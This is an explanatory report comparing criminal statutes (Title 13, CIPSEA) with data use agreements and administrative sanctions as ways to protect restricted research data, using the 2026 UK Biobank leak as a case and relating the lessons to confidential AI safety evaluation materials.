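# Criminal penalties or contracts: how restricted research data are protected, and what would deter leaks of hazardous AI evaluation materials

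## What does enforcement have to do when data are shared in confidence?

Restricted research data are data that their owners release only to approved people, under conditions, because open release could cause harm. Examples include medical records, survey answers about drug use, and census forms that still carry an address. Researchers who want such data must promise to keep them confidential, and either a criminal statute or a data use agreement can make that promise legally binding. The main US criminal statutes are Title 13, the part of the US Code that governs the Census Bureau, and the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which protects data that federal agencies collect for statistics. A data use agreement is a contract in which a researcher, and usually the researcher's institution, accepts conditions in return for access.

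A British case from 2026 shows how such a contract can fail. UK Biobank holds health data on 500,000 volunteers and lets approved researchers around the world study them, with names and addresses removed. On 14 April an anonymous researcher emailed to warn that someone was offering the data for sale on Xianyu, Alibaba's Chinese consumer marketplace. According to an oversight committee report published in June (UK Biobank, 2026), one listing was traced to an approved project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. A postgraduate there who was not registered on the project had logged in with a registered colleague's credentials, exported a file and put it up for sale. Alibaba removed the listing, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. Much of this account comes from the hospitals involved, and UK Biobank has had little chance to check it.

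The hospital had signed a data use agreement (UK Biobank's term is Material Transfer Agreement) that forbade all of this. UK Biobank banned the hospital, moved to end its approved projects and made the lead researcher delete the data. The contract gave UK Biobank very little recourse against the postgraduate, who had presumably promised it nothing. UK Biobank also shut its research platform to everyone. According to the Chinese news outlet Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), the platform had been closed for about half a year by mid-November and still needed government approval to reopen. A staged reopening has since begun, judging by the University of Manchester's notice for a users' meeting, *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026).

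### How researchers get access

How easily a researcher could leak a file depends on how the owner gives access to it. ICPSR, a social science data archive at the University of Michigan, restricts a dataset when removing the identifying details would spoil it for analysis, or when the contents are highly sensitive. Some researchers download a licensed, encrypted copy and keep it in an agreed place, such as a computer with no network connection. Others work in a remote enclave, where the data stay on the archive's servers and staff release results only after checking them for identifying details. For the most sensitive files, researchers have to travel to a supervised centre in Ann Arbor, where staff also check the results.

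Once a licensee has its own copy of the data, the owner has little except the law to control it. UK Biobank supplied data by download from 2012 and made its remote platform the default only in 2024. About 1,500 institutions could download data before the change, and about 700 whose agreements have expired have never confirmed that they deleted the data. A remote enclave gives the owner more control, provided that somebody checks what researchers export. UK Biobank's platform blocked downloads of the original files but let researchers export their own results unchecked. UK Biobank believes that the sellers modified participants' records and exported them that way.

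### Four events that enforcement must deal with

The word "breach" covers at least four different things.

People sometimes expose data by accident. The National Research Council's *Expanding Access to Research Data* (2005) describes carelessness as perhaps the most common threat to research data, citing unlocked cabinets, unencrypted files and loose talk about respondents. More recently, data have also leaked through public code repositories such as GitHub. Scientific journals commonly require researchers to publish their analysis code, and researchers sometimes upload participants' records with it.

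A breach of procedure breaks a rule of the agreement even if the data never reach an outsider, such as when a researcher lends a login to a colleague or forgets to certify that the files have been deleted. ICPSR forbids approved researchers at different institutions from passing files to each other, even when both have permission to see the same data.

Deliberate misuse means that a person with access knowingly puts the data to a forbidden use but doesn't share them. An example is looking up a neighbour in a health survey. The National Research Council regards the pledge of confidentiality as broken at that point, even if the person does nothing further. Misuse is less clear-cut when a project drifts from its declared purpose. UK Biobank's committee describes researchers who use the data for an undeclared purpose that would still count as health research in the public interest.

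In a deliberate leak, someone knowingly passes the data to people who have no right to them. The Xianyu listing was an attempt at one. An older American example, also from the National Research Council, dates from 1996, when investigators found that ten Social Security employees had taken bribes to steal confidential information from agency computers. The thieves wanted mothers' maiden names, which were used to activate other people's credit cards. When comparing legal regimes, it is better to separate leaks from misuse, because a leak gives the data to people who never made any promises about them. UK Biobank's committee groups both under "unlawful use".

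One case can include several of these events. If the colleague at the Second Xiangya Hospital lent out the login, that breached procedure, but the postgraduate's attempted sale was much worse.

Most incidents are of the milder kinds. Jang, Pienta and colleagues (2023) write in *Restricted Data Management* that, in their experience at ICPSR, organisations rarely meet a substantial breach, and the common incidents come from mistakes and ignorance of the rules. The National Research Council likewise knew of no documented harm from the misuse of research data, but added that very little is known about how many breaches occur, because they are hard to detect. A short record of leaks is therefore weak evidence that leaks are rare. UK Biobank's monitoring, for example, did not pick up the listings, and the independent expert who reviewed the case thought that UK Biobank might never have known about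 them without the tip-off.

### Crimes, contracts and administrative sanctions

Three kinds of sanction are available against someone who breaks a promise of confidentiality. In outline, and in American terms, they compare as follows.

| | Crime | Breach of contract | Administrative sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A public prosecutor | The other party to the contract | The data owner, a funder or a regulator |
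| Proof needed | Beyond a reasonable doubt | More likely than not | Whatever that body's rules require |
| What can follow | A fine or prison | Money for the loss, or a court order | Loss of access or funding, sometimes a civil fine |
| Whom it binds | Everyone the statute covers, whether or not they signed anything | The parties | Anyone who needs that body's data, money or permission |

The University of Texas' *Differences between Civil and Criminal Trials* explains that the law treats a crime as an offence against society as a whole and a breach of contract as a matter between the parties. A data owner therefore cannot decide on its own to have a leaker punished. According to U.S. Courts, the US Attorney represents the government in all federal criminal prosecutions, and a grand jury first decides whether the evidence justifies a trial. The owner can report the leak and hand over its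 logs, but must then wait for their decisions. It can sue for breach of contract without anyone's permission, though it has to pay its own lawyers.

In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about committing a man to a mental hospital, the Supreme Court explained why civil and criminal cases have different standards of proof. When private parties argue over money, society has little stake in who wins, so the two sides share the risk of a wrong verdict about equally. A criminal defendant has far more to lose, so society takes on nearly all of that risk. When data leak, several people may have held the same file or used the same login. Evidence that one of them is the most likely source could win a civil suit but fail in a criminal court.

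A civil case never ends in prison, but it can run alongside a prosecution over the same act. *What Is the Difference Between Civil and Criminal Court?* gives the example of a pedestrian who sues a drunk driver while criminal charges are pending.

CIPSEA's criminal penalties apply to knowing and wilful breaches, whereas a breach of contract does not usually depend on intent. A researcher who posts patient records by mistake has broken the agreement, as has one who sells them. A contract can therefore in principle cover all four kinds of event, while a criminal statute of this type is aimed at misuse and leaks.

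The main weakness of a contract is that, with narrow exceptions, it binds only the parties. If somebody had bought the file on Xianyu, UK Biobank would have had no agreement with the buyer to enforce. A statute can apply to people who signed nothing. Two weeks after the tip-off, the criminal investigations section of Britain's data protection regulator began examining whether a third party had committed an offence under section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly obtain or disclose personal data without the consent of the organisation in charge of them. But a statute covers only the people and data its text describes, and a prosecutor still has to get hold of the offender, who may live abroad.

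Administrative sanctions don't require a court and can take effect within days. Jang and colleagues list immediate termination of access as the usual response to a broken agreement. For some medical data, the US Department of Health and Human Services can also impose a civil fine. These sanctions are easiest to apply to institutions. That is one reason data owners want institutions to sign, because a university that could lose access for all its staff has a motive to supervise each of them. Jang and colleagues also cite research in which many data users cared more about losing access, funding or their colleagues' good opinion than about legal penalties. But a ban only affects people who want access again, so it does little to deter someone who never had an account and nothing to deter the buyer of a leaked file.

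### Five jobs for enforcement

Five tasks matter when comparing criminal penalties with contracts, and a legal regime for confidential data can do well at one and badly at another.

1. Deterring insiders. The people with lawful access have to expect that leaking will cost them more than it brings in. That depends on the penalty and also on the chance of detection, which in the UK Biobank case hung on one stranger's email.

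2. Binding later recipients. Someone who receives leaked data from an insider should be under a duty too. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, takes the UK Biobank case as an illustration and locates the core problem here, in data that travel beyond the approved researchers into commercial settings where research governance no longer applies. Inoue's remedy is oversight that continues after the owner has granted access. That would make institutions more answerable for where data go next, but it would not by itself put a stranger under any obligation.

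3. Stopping further spread. After a leak, speed counts for more than punishment. By 17 April UK Biobank had written to Alibaba's takedown address, on 20 April it asked the British government for help, and by the next morning the listings that it had reported appeared to be gone. UK Biobank had also written to the hospitals that it had linked to the listings and demanded their removal, so its contracts may have helped. They gave it no hold over Alibaba, which was not a party to them. For data that turn up in code repositories, UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* describes daily automated searches and, where the researcher does not remove the files voluntarily, takedown notices under American copyright law. Copyright is an odd tool for protecting patients, but it works on a website that has signed nothing.

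4. Resisting compelled disclosure, meaning release forced by a subpoena, a court order or a public records request. Here the data owner or the researcher may be entirely loyal and still have to hand over the file. The National Research Council ranked such demands as potentially more serious than carelessness. It recalled that in 1917 courts, draft boards and the Justice Department received personal information from the 1910 census about several hundred young men whom the government suspected of avoiding the draft. A private contract is a poor shield, because two parties cannot agree between themselves to put evidence beyond a court's reach. Protection of that kind has to come from legislation. One example is the federal certificate of confidentiality, which in most circumstances lets a researcher refuse to name the people in a study.

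5. Reassuring those who supply the data. People who doubt a promise of confidentiality may stop answering. After the 2000 US census, 86 percent of survey respondents who believed in none of three suggested misuses of census answers had mailed back their forms, against 74 percent of those who believed in all three. The gap may partly reflect a general distrust of government, and in 1990 privacy attitudes explained only 1.3 percent of the variation in returns, though that still meant many extra households for the Census Bureau to visit. At UK Biobank 158 participants had confirmed their withdrawal by 22 May, out of roughly 425,000 whom it could contact, and another 109 were undecided. Earlier press coverage of the use of its data by researchers in China had led 166 to leave, with no sale involved. Reassurance evidently depends on more than whether the data are secure.

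Enforcement has to do the same five jobs for hazardous evaluation materials, which are test questions, answers, transcripts, methods or findings from AI safety tests that could help someone cause serious harm if released. Evaluators, the people and organisations that test AI models for developers, governments or the public, hold these materials in confidence much as researchers hold restricted data, but no legislature has passed a law like Title 13 for them. A leak could harm people with no connection to the tests, so binding later recipients and stopping further spread are more pressing than they are for a health survey.

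## Whom do Title 13 and CIPSEA bind, and what do they threaten?

Under Title 13 and CIPSEA, a researcher can go to prison for leaking statistical data, but both laws apply only to people who have a particular job or role at a federal agency and, in nearly all cases, have also sworn an oath. An agency that wants to show its records to a university economist must therefore first make the economist something like a temporary official.

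### What Title 13 forbids

The central rule is section 9, which the Census Bureau's *Title 13* reprints together with the penalty clause. It binds the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the Bureau, the department's officers and employees, and local "census liaisons", who check address lists on behalf of cities and counties. Section 9 forbids them to do three things with the information that people and businesses supply:

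- use it for anything except the statistical purpose for which the Bureau collected it;
- publish anything from which a reader could identify the data of a particular person or business;
- let anyone but the department's sworn officers and employees examine the individual forms.

On its own, the last rule would keep out every university researcher. But section 23(c) of *Title 13*, which Congress added in 1976, lets the Secretary use temporary staff, including employees of private organisations, to help the Bureau with its work, "but only if such temporary staff is sworn" to observe section 9. Outsiders admitted this way have special sworn status. Because the law treats them as assisting the Bureau, the Bureau has traditionally asked applicants to show how their projects would benefit its own programmes.

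Section 214 makes it a crime to publish or communicate information that section 9 protects, if the person obtained it through their work under Title 13. The section applies to employees and temporary staff who have taken an oath, and to all liaisons. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, a $5,000 fine, or both. The section covers anyone "being or having been" in one of these positions, so a researcher who finished a project twenty years ago can still commit the offence.

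The amendment notes to section 214 in the U.S. Code's *Title 13* show that Congress extended the offence to temporary staff in 1976. The same act raised the maximum prison term from two years to five and created section 23(c), which gave outsiders access to the data.

### How a researcher gets special sworn status

The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025) describes how researchers get access. They apply through the standard application process, a common route to the federal statistical agencies' restricted data. They must belong to an approved project, undergo a background investigation and give fingerprints. Approval usually takes 12 to 24 weeks, or longer if a state or local government must also agree.

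The researcher then swears the Census Bureau's *Oath of Non-Disclosure*, promising not to disclose anything in the Bureau's schedules, lists or statements to anyone, "either during or after employment". The Bureau describes this as a lifetime obligation. Before or immediately after starting, and again every year, the researcher takes four courses, on data stewardship, Title 13, tax data and cyber security. The tax course is included because the Internal Revenue Service shares some tax records with the Bureau, and those have their own, very similar criminal penalties. Researchers work in Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, secure sites around the country.

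Most of these steps help prevent leaks. The background check may turn away some risky applicants, and the secure site makes it hard to remove a file. The oath and training records would also help a prosecutor, because someone who recently took a course on Title 13 can't easily claim not to know what it says.

### Why the fine is both $5,000 and $250,000

Section 214 sets a maximum fine of $5,000, yet the Bureau tells people who take the oath that they could be fined $250,000. The higher figure comes from the general federal law on fines, section 3571 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. That law sets an individual's maximum fine at the greatest of several amounts, including the amount in the law that defines the offence and, for any felony, $250,000. Violating section 214 is a felony because it carries up to five years in prison. The lower figure would prevail only if section 214 exempted the offence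 from section 3571 "by specific reference", which it does not. Congress wrote the $5,000 figure in 1976, eight years before it enacted section 3571, and has never updated it.

The Congressional Research Service is more cautious than the Bureau, writing only that "it is possible" that violations of section 214, and of the similar tax offence, may be subject to the higher fines. In its manual for tax prosecutors, the Justice Department (2024) concludes that the higher limits control for tax crimes because Congress did not exempt them, and it cites a 2005 appeals court decision to that effect. The same reasoning applies equally to section 214, so the Bureau's figure is probably right, although the court decision concerned tax crimes rather than census data.

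The maximum fine may be even higher for someone who leaks for money, because Section 3571 also allows a fine of twice the offender's gain or twice the victims' loss. Someone who sold a census file for $1 million could face a fine of $2 million.

### Whom CIPSEA covers

CIPSEA covers data that any federal agency, not just the Census Bureau, acquires for exclusively statistical purposes under a pledge of confidentiality. Congress passed it in 2002 and replaced it in 2019 with a similar text in Title 44 of the US Code.

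CIPSEA's equivalent of special sworn status is the agent. Section 3561 of the U.S. Code's *Title 44* (2022) recognises four kinds of agent:

- a university researcher or an employee of a private organisation, including anyone with special sworn status at the Census Bureau;
- a person who works under the authority of another government body that has an agreement with the agency;
- a self-employed researcher, a consultant, or a contractor and its employees;
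- a contractor, or a contractor's employee, who designs or maintains the systems that store the data.

Agents must also agree in writing to obey every law that affects the agency's information. All agents except the system contractors work under the control of an agency officer or employee.

Any federal agency can collect data under CIPSEA, but only a statistical agency or unit can appoint agents under it. The Office of Management and Budget's *Implementation Guidance for Title V of the E-Government Act* (2006) listed twelve such bodies, including the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the National Center for Health Statistics. A regulator that runs an occasional survey can promise its respondents CIPSEA protection, but its own staff must collect the data unless another law lets it use agents.

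### The elements of the CIPSEA offence

Section 3572(f) of Title 44 of the U.S. Code defines a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. A prosecutor must prove each of the following.

1. The defendant was an officer, employee or agent of an agency that acquires information for exclusively statistical purposes.
2. The defendant had taken the oath of office or had sworn to observe CIPSEA's limits. A signed agreement makes somebody an agent, but the offence also requires an oath, so an agency that collects signatures and forgets the swearing may leave itself without a criminal sanction.
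3. The information came to the defendant because of that position.
4. The defendant knew that the law prohibited disclosure of "the specific information". A general awareness that the agency has confidentiality rules may not be enough.
5. The defendant "willfully" disclosed it.
6. The recipient was a person or agency not entitled to have it.

The fourth element is unusual because ignorance of the law is normally no excuse, yet here the prosecutor must show that the defendant knew the disclosure was unlawful. "Willfully" often has a similar meaning. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about unlicensed gun dealing, the Supreme Court took it to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. Since CIPSEA requires that knowledge separately, "willfully" probably serves mainly to make clear that the disclosure must be deliberate.

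Section 214 of Title 13 does not specify a state of mind. Federal courts rarely take such an omission to mean that none is required. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), a case about threats posted on Facebook, the Supreme Court said it reads into a criminal statute whatever mental element is needed to separate wrongful conduct from innocent conduct. A court would therefore probably require at least that the defendant knew what they were passing on, but it might not require that they knew about Title 13. Courts have had little occasion to settle this because there are almost no prosecutions on the public record.

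| | Title 13, section 214 | CIPSEA, section 3572(f) |
|---|---|---|
| Persons covered | Sworn employees and temporary staff of the Census Bureau; local census liaisons | Sworn officers, employees and agents of an agency that acquires data for exclusively statistical purposes |
| Conduct | Publishing or communicating information that section 9 protects | Disclosing protected information to a person or agency not entitled to it |
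| State of mind | None stated, though a court would probably require some knowledge | Knowing that the law prohibits disclosure of the specific information, and disclosing it wilfully |
| Maximum penalty | Five years in prison; a fine of $5,000 in the text, probably $250,000 in practice | Five years in prison; a fine of $250,000 |
| Duration | Life, because the text includes former staff | No end date, but no express mention of former agents |

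CIPSEA refers to a person "being" an officer, employee or agent, and omits Title 13's "having been". The natural reading is that the person must have held the position when they received the data. A leak after the project ends would then still be a crime, though a defence lawyer could argue otherwise.

### One email under both laws

Suppose a researcher deliberately emails a file of identifiable records to a co-author at another university who has no clearance to see it.

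If the records are Census Bureau data and the sender has special sworn status, every element of section 214 is present. The sender took the oath, got the data through work for the Bureau, and communicated them to a co-author who had not sworn. It does not matter that the co-author is trustworthy or that the two are working on the same paper. If the records come from the National Center for Health Statistics and the sender is a sworn agent, the sender has probably committed the CIPSEA offence, provided the prosecutor can prove the sender knew of the prohibition. Recent training would be strong evidence of that knowledge.

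A sender might instead remove the names first and believe that this makes the file safe to share. CIPSEA treats data as identifiable if someone could reasonably infer a respondent's identity "by either direct or indirect means", so a file with an exact birth date, an occupation and a small town may still be identifiable. But a sender who honestly thought the file was anonymous did not know that the law prohibited its disclosure, and so has a defence under CIPSEA. Whether the same belief is a defence under Title 13 depends on what a court decides section 214 requires the sender to have known.

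If the email program fills in the wrong address and the file goes to a stranger, CIPSEA's offence does not apply, because the disclosure was not wilful. A conviction under Title 13 also looks unlikely, though the text does not rule it out. If the co-author who received the original email forwards it to a journalist, the co-author commits neither offence, because he or she swore no oath and held no position at the agency. The journalist also commits neither offence by publishing it.

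### What the two offences leave out

These criminal provisions therefore mostly don't cover accidents, later recipients, or people who gained access without swearing the oath. In the Second Xiangya Hospital case, a postgraduate used a colleague's login to take the UK Biobank file. If the file had contained Census Bureau data, section 214 would not have applied to the postgraduate. It might have applied to the colleague, if the colleague had sworn the oath and lent the login knowing that the postgraduate would look at the records.

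Private misuse is a less obvious gap. Section 9 of Title 13 forbids any non-statistical use, and section 3572(b) of CIPSEA similarly limits officers, employees and agents to statistical purposes, but both offences require the person to pass the information to someone else. A researcher who looks up a neighbour's income and tells nobody breaks the confidentiality rule but commits neither crime, so the five-year sentence does not apply. The agency can still withdraw access, and other laws may apply.

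Section 9 also binds the Secretary of Commerce by name, but section 214 refers to employees, staff members and liaisons, not the Secretary. If the executive branch ordered an unlawful release, the federal prosecutors responsible for punishing it would work for the same president as the people who ordered it.

Both laws also protect only information that respondents supply to the government for statistical purposes, which CIPSEA defines as describing or analyzing groups without identifying their members. An evaluator's test questions, or a transcript in which a model gives dangerous instructions, would hardly qualify, even if a federal agency ran the test and everyone involved had sworn an oath. Congress would have to create a new category of protected information before either law's approach could apply to hazardous evaluation materials.

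### A shield against subpoenas and records requests

Both laws have separate provisions that protect against compelled disclosure. Title 13's are stronger, partly because Congress amended them after an adverse Supreme Court ruling.

In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Federal Trade Commission was investigating a paper company's acquisitions and demanded the company's own copies of its census forms. The company refused because the government had promised that the forms were confidential. The Supreme Court ruled for the Commission. The majority held that the Census Act restricted what officials could do with the forms they received but did not cover the company's copies, so an investigator who could not get a form from the Bureau could demand the copy from the company.

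Congress closed the gap in less than a year. Section 9 now makes copies that a business or person has kept "immune from legal process" and bars their use as evidence in any judicial or administrative proceeding without the owner's consent. No other part of the government may require anyone to hand them over. Unlike either criminal offence, this rule protects information held outside the agency. It protects the copies from the government and the courts but does not stop the company from publishing them. CIPSEA's confidentiality section has no matching provision. It covers information "acquired by an agency", so the argument that won in *St. Regis* may still apply to a company's own copy of a CIPSEA survey form.

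*Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982) tested the protection of records held by the Bureau itself. After the 1980 census, Denver and Essex County, New Jersey, believed that the Bureau had undercounted their residents and wanted its address lists to prove it. Essex County requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records, and Denver sought them through discovery, the process by which parties to a lawsuit obtain evidence from each other. The Supreme Court refused both, holding that sections 8 and 9 bar all disclosure of raw census data reported by or on behalf of individuals. It treated the address lists as raw data even though they contained no answers about anyone's private life. In 1994 Congress gave local governments much of what the two had wanted by creating the census liaisons, who can see addresses and are subject to section 214.

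CIPSEA forbids an agency to disclose identifiable data for a "nonstatistical purpose" without the respondent's consent. Section 3561 defines that term to include release under the Freedom of Information Act, so the White House guidance treats CIPSEA as one of the statutes that exempt records from release. The term also covers law enforcement, regulation and court proceedings. However, an agency can give law enforcement a respondent's answers in order to prosecute the respondent for lying in them, and CIPSEA does not affect Congress's power to obtain data for a statistical purpose, including oversight.

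### How the shield can fail

Congress can override the confidentiality protections it creates. The Second War Powers Act of 1942 allowed the Secretary of Commerce to give census information to other federal agencies for use in the war, despite existing confidentiality rules. William Seltzer and Margo Anderson (2007) found records of one such release in *Census Confidentiality under the Second War Powers Act*. In August 1943 the Treasury Secretary, on behalf of the Secret Service, asked for the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The Census Bureau supplied a list of 79 people within about a week. The release was legal, even though the people on the list had answered the 1940 census under a promise of confidentiality. The provision lapsed in 1947.

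After the attacks of September 2001, Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act let the FBI seek court orders for "any tangible things" relevant to certain terrorism and intelligence investigations. Census forms are tangible things, which raised the question of whether Congress had again overridden census confidentiality, this time without mentioning the census. The Commerce Department asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, whether the FBI could use this or any other power in the act to obtain census forms.

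The Office of Legal Counsel's *Census Confidentiality and the PATRIOT Act* (2010) concluded that section 215 of the PATRIOT Act does not override census confidentiality. The opinion concedes that the section's wording could be read to cover census records. But since 1944 the executive branch had presumed that a general law on access to information does not override census confidentiality unless Congress makes that very clear. The office had applied this presumption as recently as 1999, to a law on sharing people's immigration status. Congress had also shown in the same act that it knew how to write an explicit exception. Section 508 let the Attorney General obtain confidential records from the National Center for Education Statistics for terrorism cases.

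This result is reassuring, but it rests on a contested interpretation of the law. The Justice Department's National Security Division argued that a court could order the Secretary to hand over the forms, while the FBI sided with the Commerce Department. The opinion does not address records held by third parties or information that the government might collect through surveillance, and a later administration can ask the office to reconsider. The public could not read the opinion until EFF, a digital rights group, won a four-year lawsuit for its release.

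In 2018 a lawsuit over the plan to add a citizenship question to the census brought out an internal Justice Department email. Talking Points Memo's *Newly Released DOJ Email Prompts Questions About Census Confidentiality* reported that the email raised doubts about whether the department still stood by the 2010 opinion. Officials were drafting answers for a member of Congress, and one advised against saying too much in case the issue came up for debate again. Section 215 lapsed in 2020, but the presumption the office relied on matters for any broad information-gathering law that Congress passes.

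The most recent disputes have mostly concerned records outside these protections. In early 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting initiative, sought access to sensitive records across the federal government. According to the Congressional Research Service, unions and other groups sued under the Privacy Act, a 1974 law that restricts agencies' disclosure of personal records. That act is much weaker than Title 13 because it lets an agency share records with any of its own officers and employees who need them for their duties. Much of the litigation concerned the scope of that exception. Title 13 has no comparable exception for non-statistical work, and WHQR (2025) reported that, as of June, the Census Bureau had not been implicated in these cases.

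The Bureau may lose public trust anyway. Nancy Bates, a former Bureau researcher, told the station that people do not distinguish well between federal agencies and may assume that DOGE has their census answers too. According to OPB (2025), 28 percent of respondents to a 2018 survey were already very or extremely concerned that the Bureau would not keep their 2020 answers confidential.

Administrative records, which agencies collect to run programmes, are also much easier for the government to combine. A coalition including the League of Women Voters sued over SAVE, a database that pools personal information and lets officials check citizenship. CREW's *Lawsuit challenges Trump administration's illegal national citizenship database* reports that on 25 September 2026 the Supreme Court allowed the government to keep using SAVE during an appeal.

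A separate dispute in 2026 concerns the statistics the Census Bureau publishes. To meet its duty under section 9, the Bureau has added "noise" to them, meaning small random changes that make it harder to work out any one household's answers. In June the administration ordered the Bureau to stop. The Census Project's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) cites experts who think the order makes it harder, if not impossible, to protect confidentiality and still release useful figures for small areas and groups. Section 9 still applies, so the Bureau has to withhold what it can no longer disguise, as its officials conceded in August, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. The order gives no one access to individual forms, but it shows that an administration can change how the Bureau protects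 confidentiality without amending the statute.

Protection for population census records also ends after 72 years, when the government opens them to the public under an agreement between the Census Bureau and the National Archives. Congress endorsed the agreement in 1978.

### How statistical agencies managed before CIPSEA

Before 2002, many agencies promised confidentiality with much less legal backing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, asks employers about jobs, wages and prices. According to the National Academies' *Practice 8*, agencies in its position had to rely on strong policy statements, court precedents and custom. The Bureau could cite its policy and record of never releasing individual answers, but no statute like section 9 obliged a judge or another department to respect its promise.

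The National Academies warn that a court's reading of another law, or a decision by the executive, could have forced an agency in that position to disclose data it had promised to protect. In the early 1990s, for example, the Justice Department concluded that existing energy laws required the Energy Information Administration, which collects figures from oil and gas companies, to share company-level data with federal antitrust lawyers.

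This weakness was known by 1971, when a presidential commission recommended that agencies not promise confidentiality unless they had the legal authority to uphold the promise. In 1997 the Office of Management and Budget issued an order, covering twelve statistical agencies, to assure respondents that nobody in government would use their answers against them. But an order from the executive branch cannot override a statute or a court, so the pledge included the words "unless otherwise compelled by law". CIPSEA removed the need for that qualification in most cases. It also bars the Energy Information Administration from using the energy laws to release identifiable data for non-statistical purposes, provided that the agency collected the data under a pledge and designated them as exclusively statistical.

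## What can a data owner do when a data use agreement is broken?

When a researcher breaks a data use agreement, the data owner can withdraw access, report the breach to the researcher's university and funders, and sue, though contract law limits what the owner can win.

ICPSR's *Restricted Data Use Agreement for Restricted Data in the Virtual Data Enclave* shows how a careful owner prepares for a breach. It covers data from the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US government agency that gives aid grants to some of the world's poorest countries. Details in the data could be combined to identify a person, household or business. Researchers can see the data only in ICPSR's remote enclave, which blocks downloads and email. To leak the data, someone would probably have to photograph the screen or copy figures by hand, and the agreement forbids both.

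### Who signs

The parties to the agreement are the University of Michigan (of which ICPSR is a part), the lead researcher and the researcher's institution. An official authorized to make contracts signs for the institution. The other members of the research team don't sign anything, but they accept a confidentiality pledge on the enclave's login screen. The institution makes the agreement's promises on their behalf.

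The institution also accepts liability, "to the extent permitted by law", for anything the lead researcher or the team does with the data. Without this clause, a university could argue that it owed nothing because an employee who deliberately leaked a file was acting outside the job. A university is much more likely than a doctoral student to be able to pay. The university also has disciplinary powers that ICPSR lacks, so the agreement requires it to investigate alleged violations and treat confirmed ones like scientific misconduct.

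In a case like the one at the Second Xiangya Hospital, the institution would be held responsible for a registered colleague who had lent out a login. But, as Jang and colleagues point out, freelance journalists and others without an institution can't get access at all.

### Five days to report

The institution must report any unauthorised access, use or disclosure in writing within five business days of learning about it. The same deadline applies if a researcher identifies a respondent, and the researcher must not tell anyone else. After a violation, the lead researcher must stop work, send ICPSR a notarised affidavit acknowledging what happened, and reapply for access.

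These duties work best for honest mistakes. A researcher who left the screen in view of a visitor will probably report it, and the affidavit then gives ICPSR sworn evidence without a lawsuit. A deliberate leaker is unlikely to report anything, so ICPSR depends on a colleague noticing the leak.

ICPSR's reporting deadline of five business days is also long when a file is spreading. In the UK Biobank case, the tip-off came on a Tuesday, and the listings appeared to be gone by the following Tuesday. An institution that learned of the listings on the first Tuesday could have waited until the second to report them and still met ICPSR's deadline. Some funders require a report within one hour, according to Jang and colleagues.

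### The "irreparable harm" clause

The institution acknowledges in the agreement that any breach will cause ICPSR "irreparable harm", which money cannot adequately compensate, and that ICPSR will be entitled to an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A court could order a researcher to stop sharing a file, delete every copy and name the people who received it. A judge can fine or jail someone who disobeys, but the punishment is for defying the court rather than for breaking the contract.

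The clause is there because a court will not usually grant an injunction before trial unless the plaintiff is likely to suffer harm that money can't repair. But the clause may not be enough. Loeb & Loeb's *Inspection Management Systems Inc v Open Door* (2009) describes a case in which the plaintiff's only evidence of irreparable harm was a similar clause in its licence agreement. The federal court held that it had to decide for itself whether such harm existed. The law firm Davis+Gilbert describes a similar problem for Liberty Tax, which sought an injunction against a former franchisee. Her contract acknowledged that a breach would cause irreparable harm, but she testified that she no longer had any of the company's confidential information, and the company did not rebut this.

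Delaware's courts essentially treat irreparable-harm clauses as binding admissions, while federal courts give them little or no weight, according to Mondaq's *Contracting for Irreparable Harm May Not Be as Effective as You Think*. But in 2016 Delaware's Court of Chancery refused to treat one as conclusive in a dispute over an investor's right to information, according to the law firm Morris James. ICPSR's agreement does not specify which state's law applies or which court will hear a dispute, so ICPSR can't count on a court that gives such clauses weight.

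A data owner would probably have a stronger case than these plaintiffs, because no payment can make a leaked medical record secret again. Its bigger problem is that the information may spread before a court can act. In June 2020 the US government asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia to stop John Bolton, a former national security adviser, from publishing a memoir that it said contained sensitive information. By then the book had been "printed, bound, and shipped across the country" (*United States of America v. John R. Bolton*, 2020). More than 200,000 copies existed, according to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University, and many journalists already had one.

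Judge Royce Lamberth thought that Bolton had "gambled with the national security of the United States" but refused the injunction because it would not prevent the harm. The book had already spread too far to contain, he explained in a passage reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. A data file can spread much faster than a book, so an injunction is most useful when a leaker has only threatened to publish, or when only a few known people have copies.

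### Indemnity and the funder's right to sue

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. If survey respondents sued the University of Michigan over a leak, the researcher's institution would have to reimburse Michigan, except for any share of the loss that Michigan's own negligence caused.

The institution makes this promise only "to the extent not prohibited under applicable law", and under the agreement it keeps any legal immunities it has. Many states restrict open-ended promises of public money by law. The qualification allows state universities there to sign, but the indemnity may then be worth little or nothing.

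MCC does not sign the agreement, and someone who is not a party to a contract normally can't enforce it. The agreement therefore names MCC as a third-party beneficiary, with the right to sue the lead researcher or the institution directly and seek any remedy available to ICPSR. This is useful because the organisation that distributes data may not have the most at stake. According to UIDP's *Contract Accord 14* (2019), a guide to research contracts between universities and companies, the provider of data from several sources is often a steward rather than an owner. The people described in the data have the most to lose, but the agreement gives them no express right to sue.

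### ICPSR's ladder of sanctions

ICPSR's *Policies on Terms of Use Violations* sets out the steps that may follow a breach, and only the last needs a court.

1. ICPSR can revoke the agreement, demand the data back and refuse the researcher any of its data in future.
2. It can report the researcher to the institution's research integrity officer or ethics board. The institution's own sanctions may go as far as revoking tenure or dismissal.
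3. If the breach violated the confidentiality of research subjects, ICPSR can report it to the federal Office for Human Research Protections. An investigation could lead to sanctions on the whole institution, including the suspension of all its research grants.
4. A court may award damages to the people or groups that the breach harmed.

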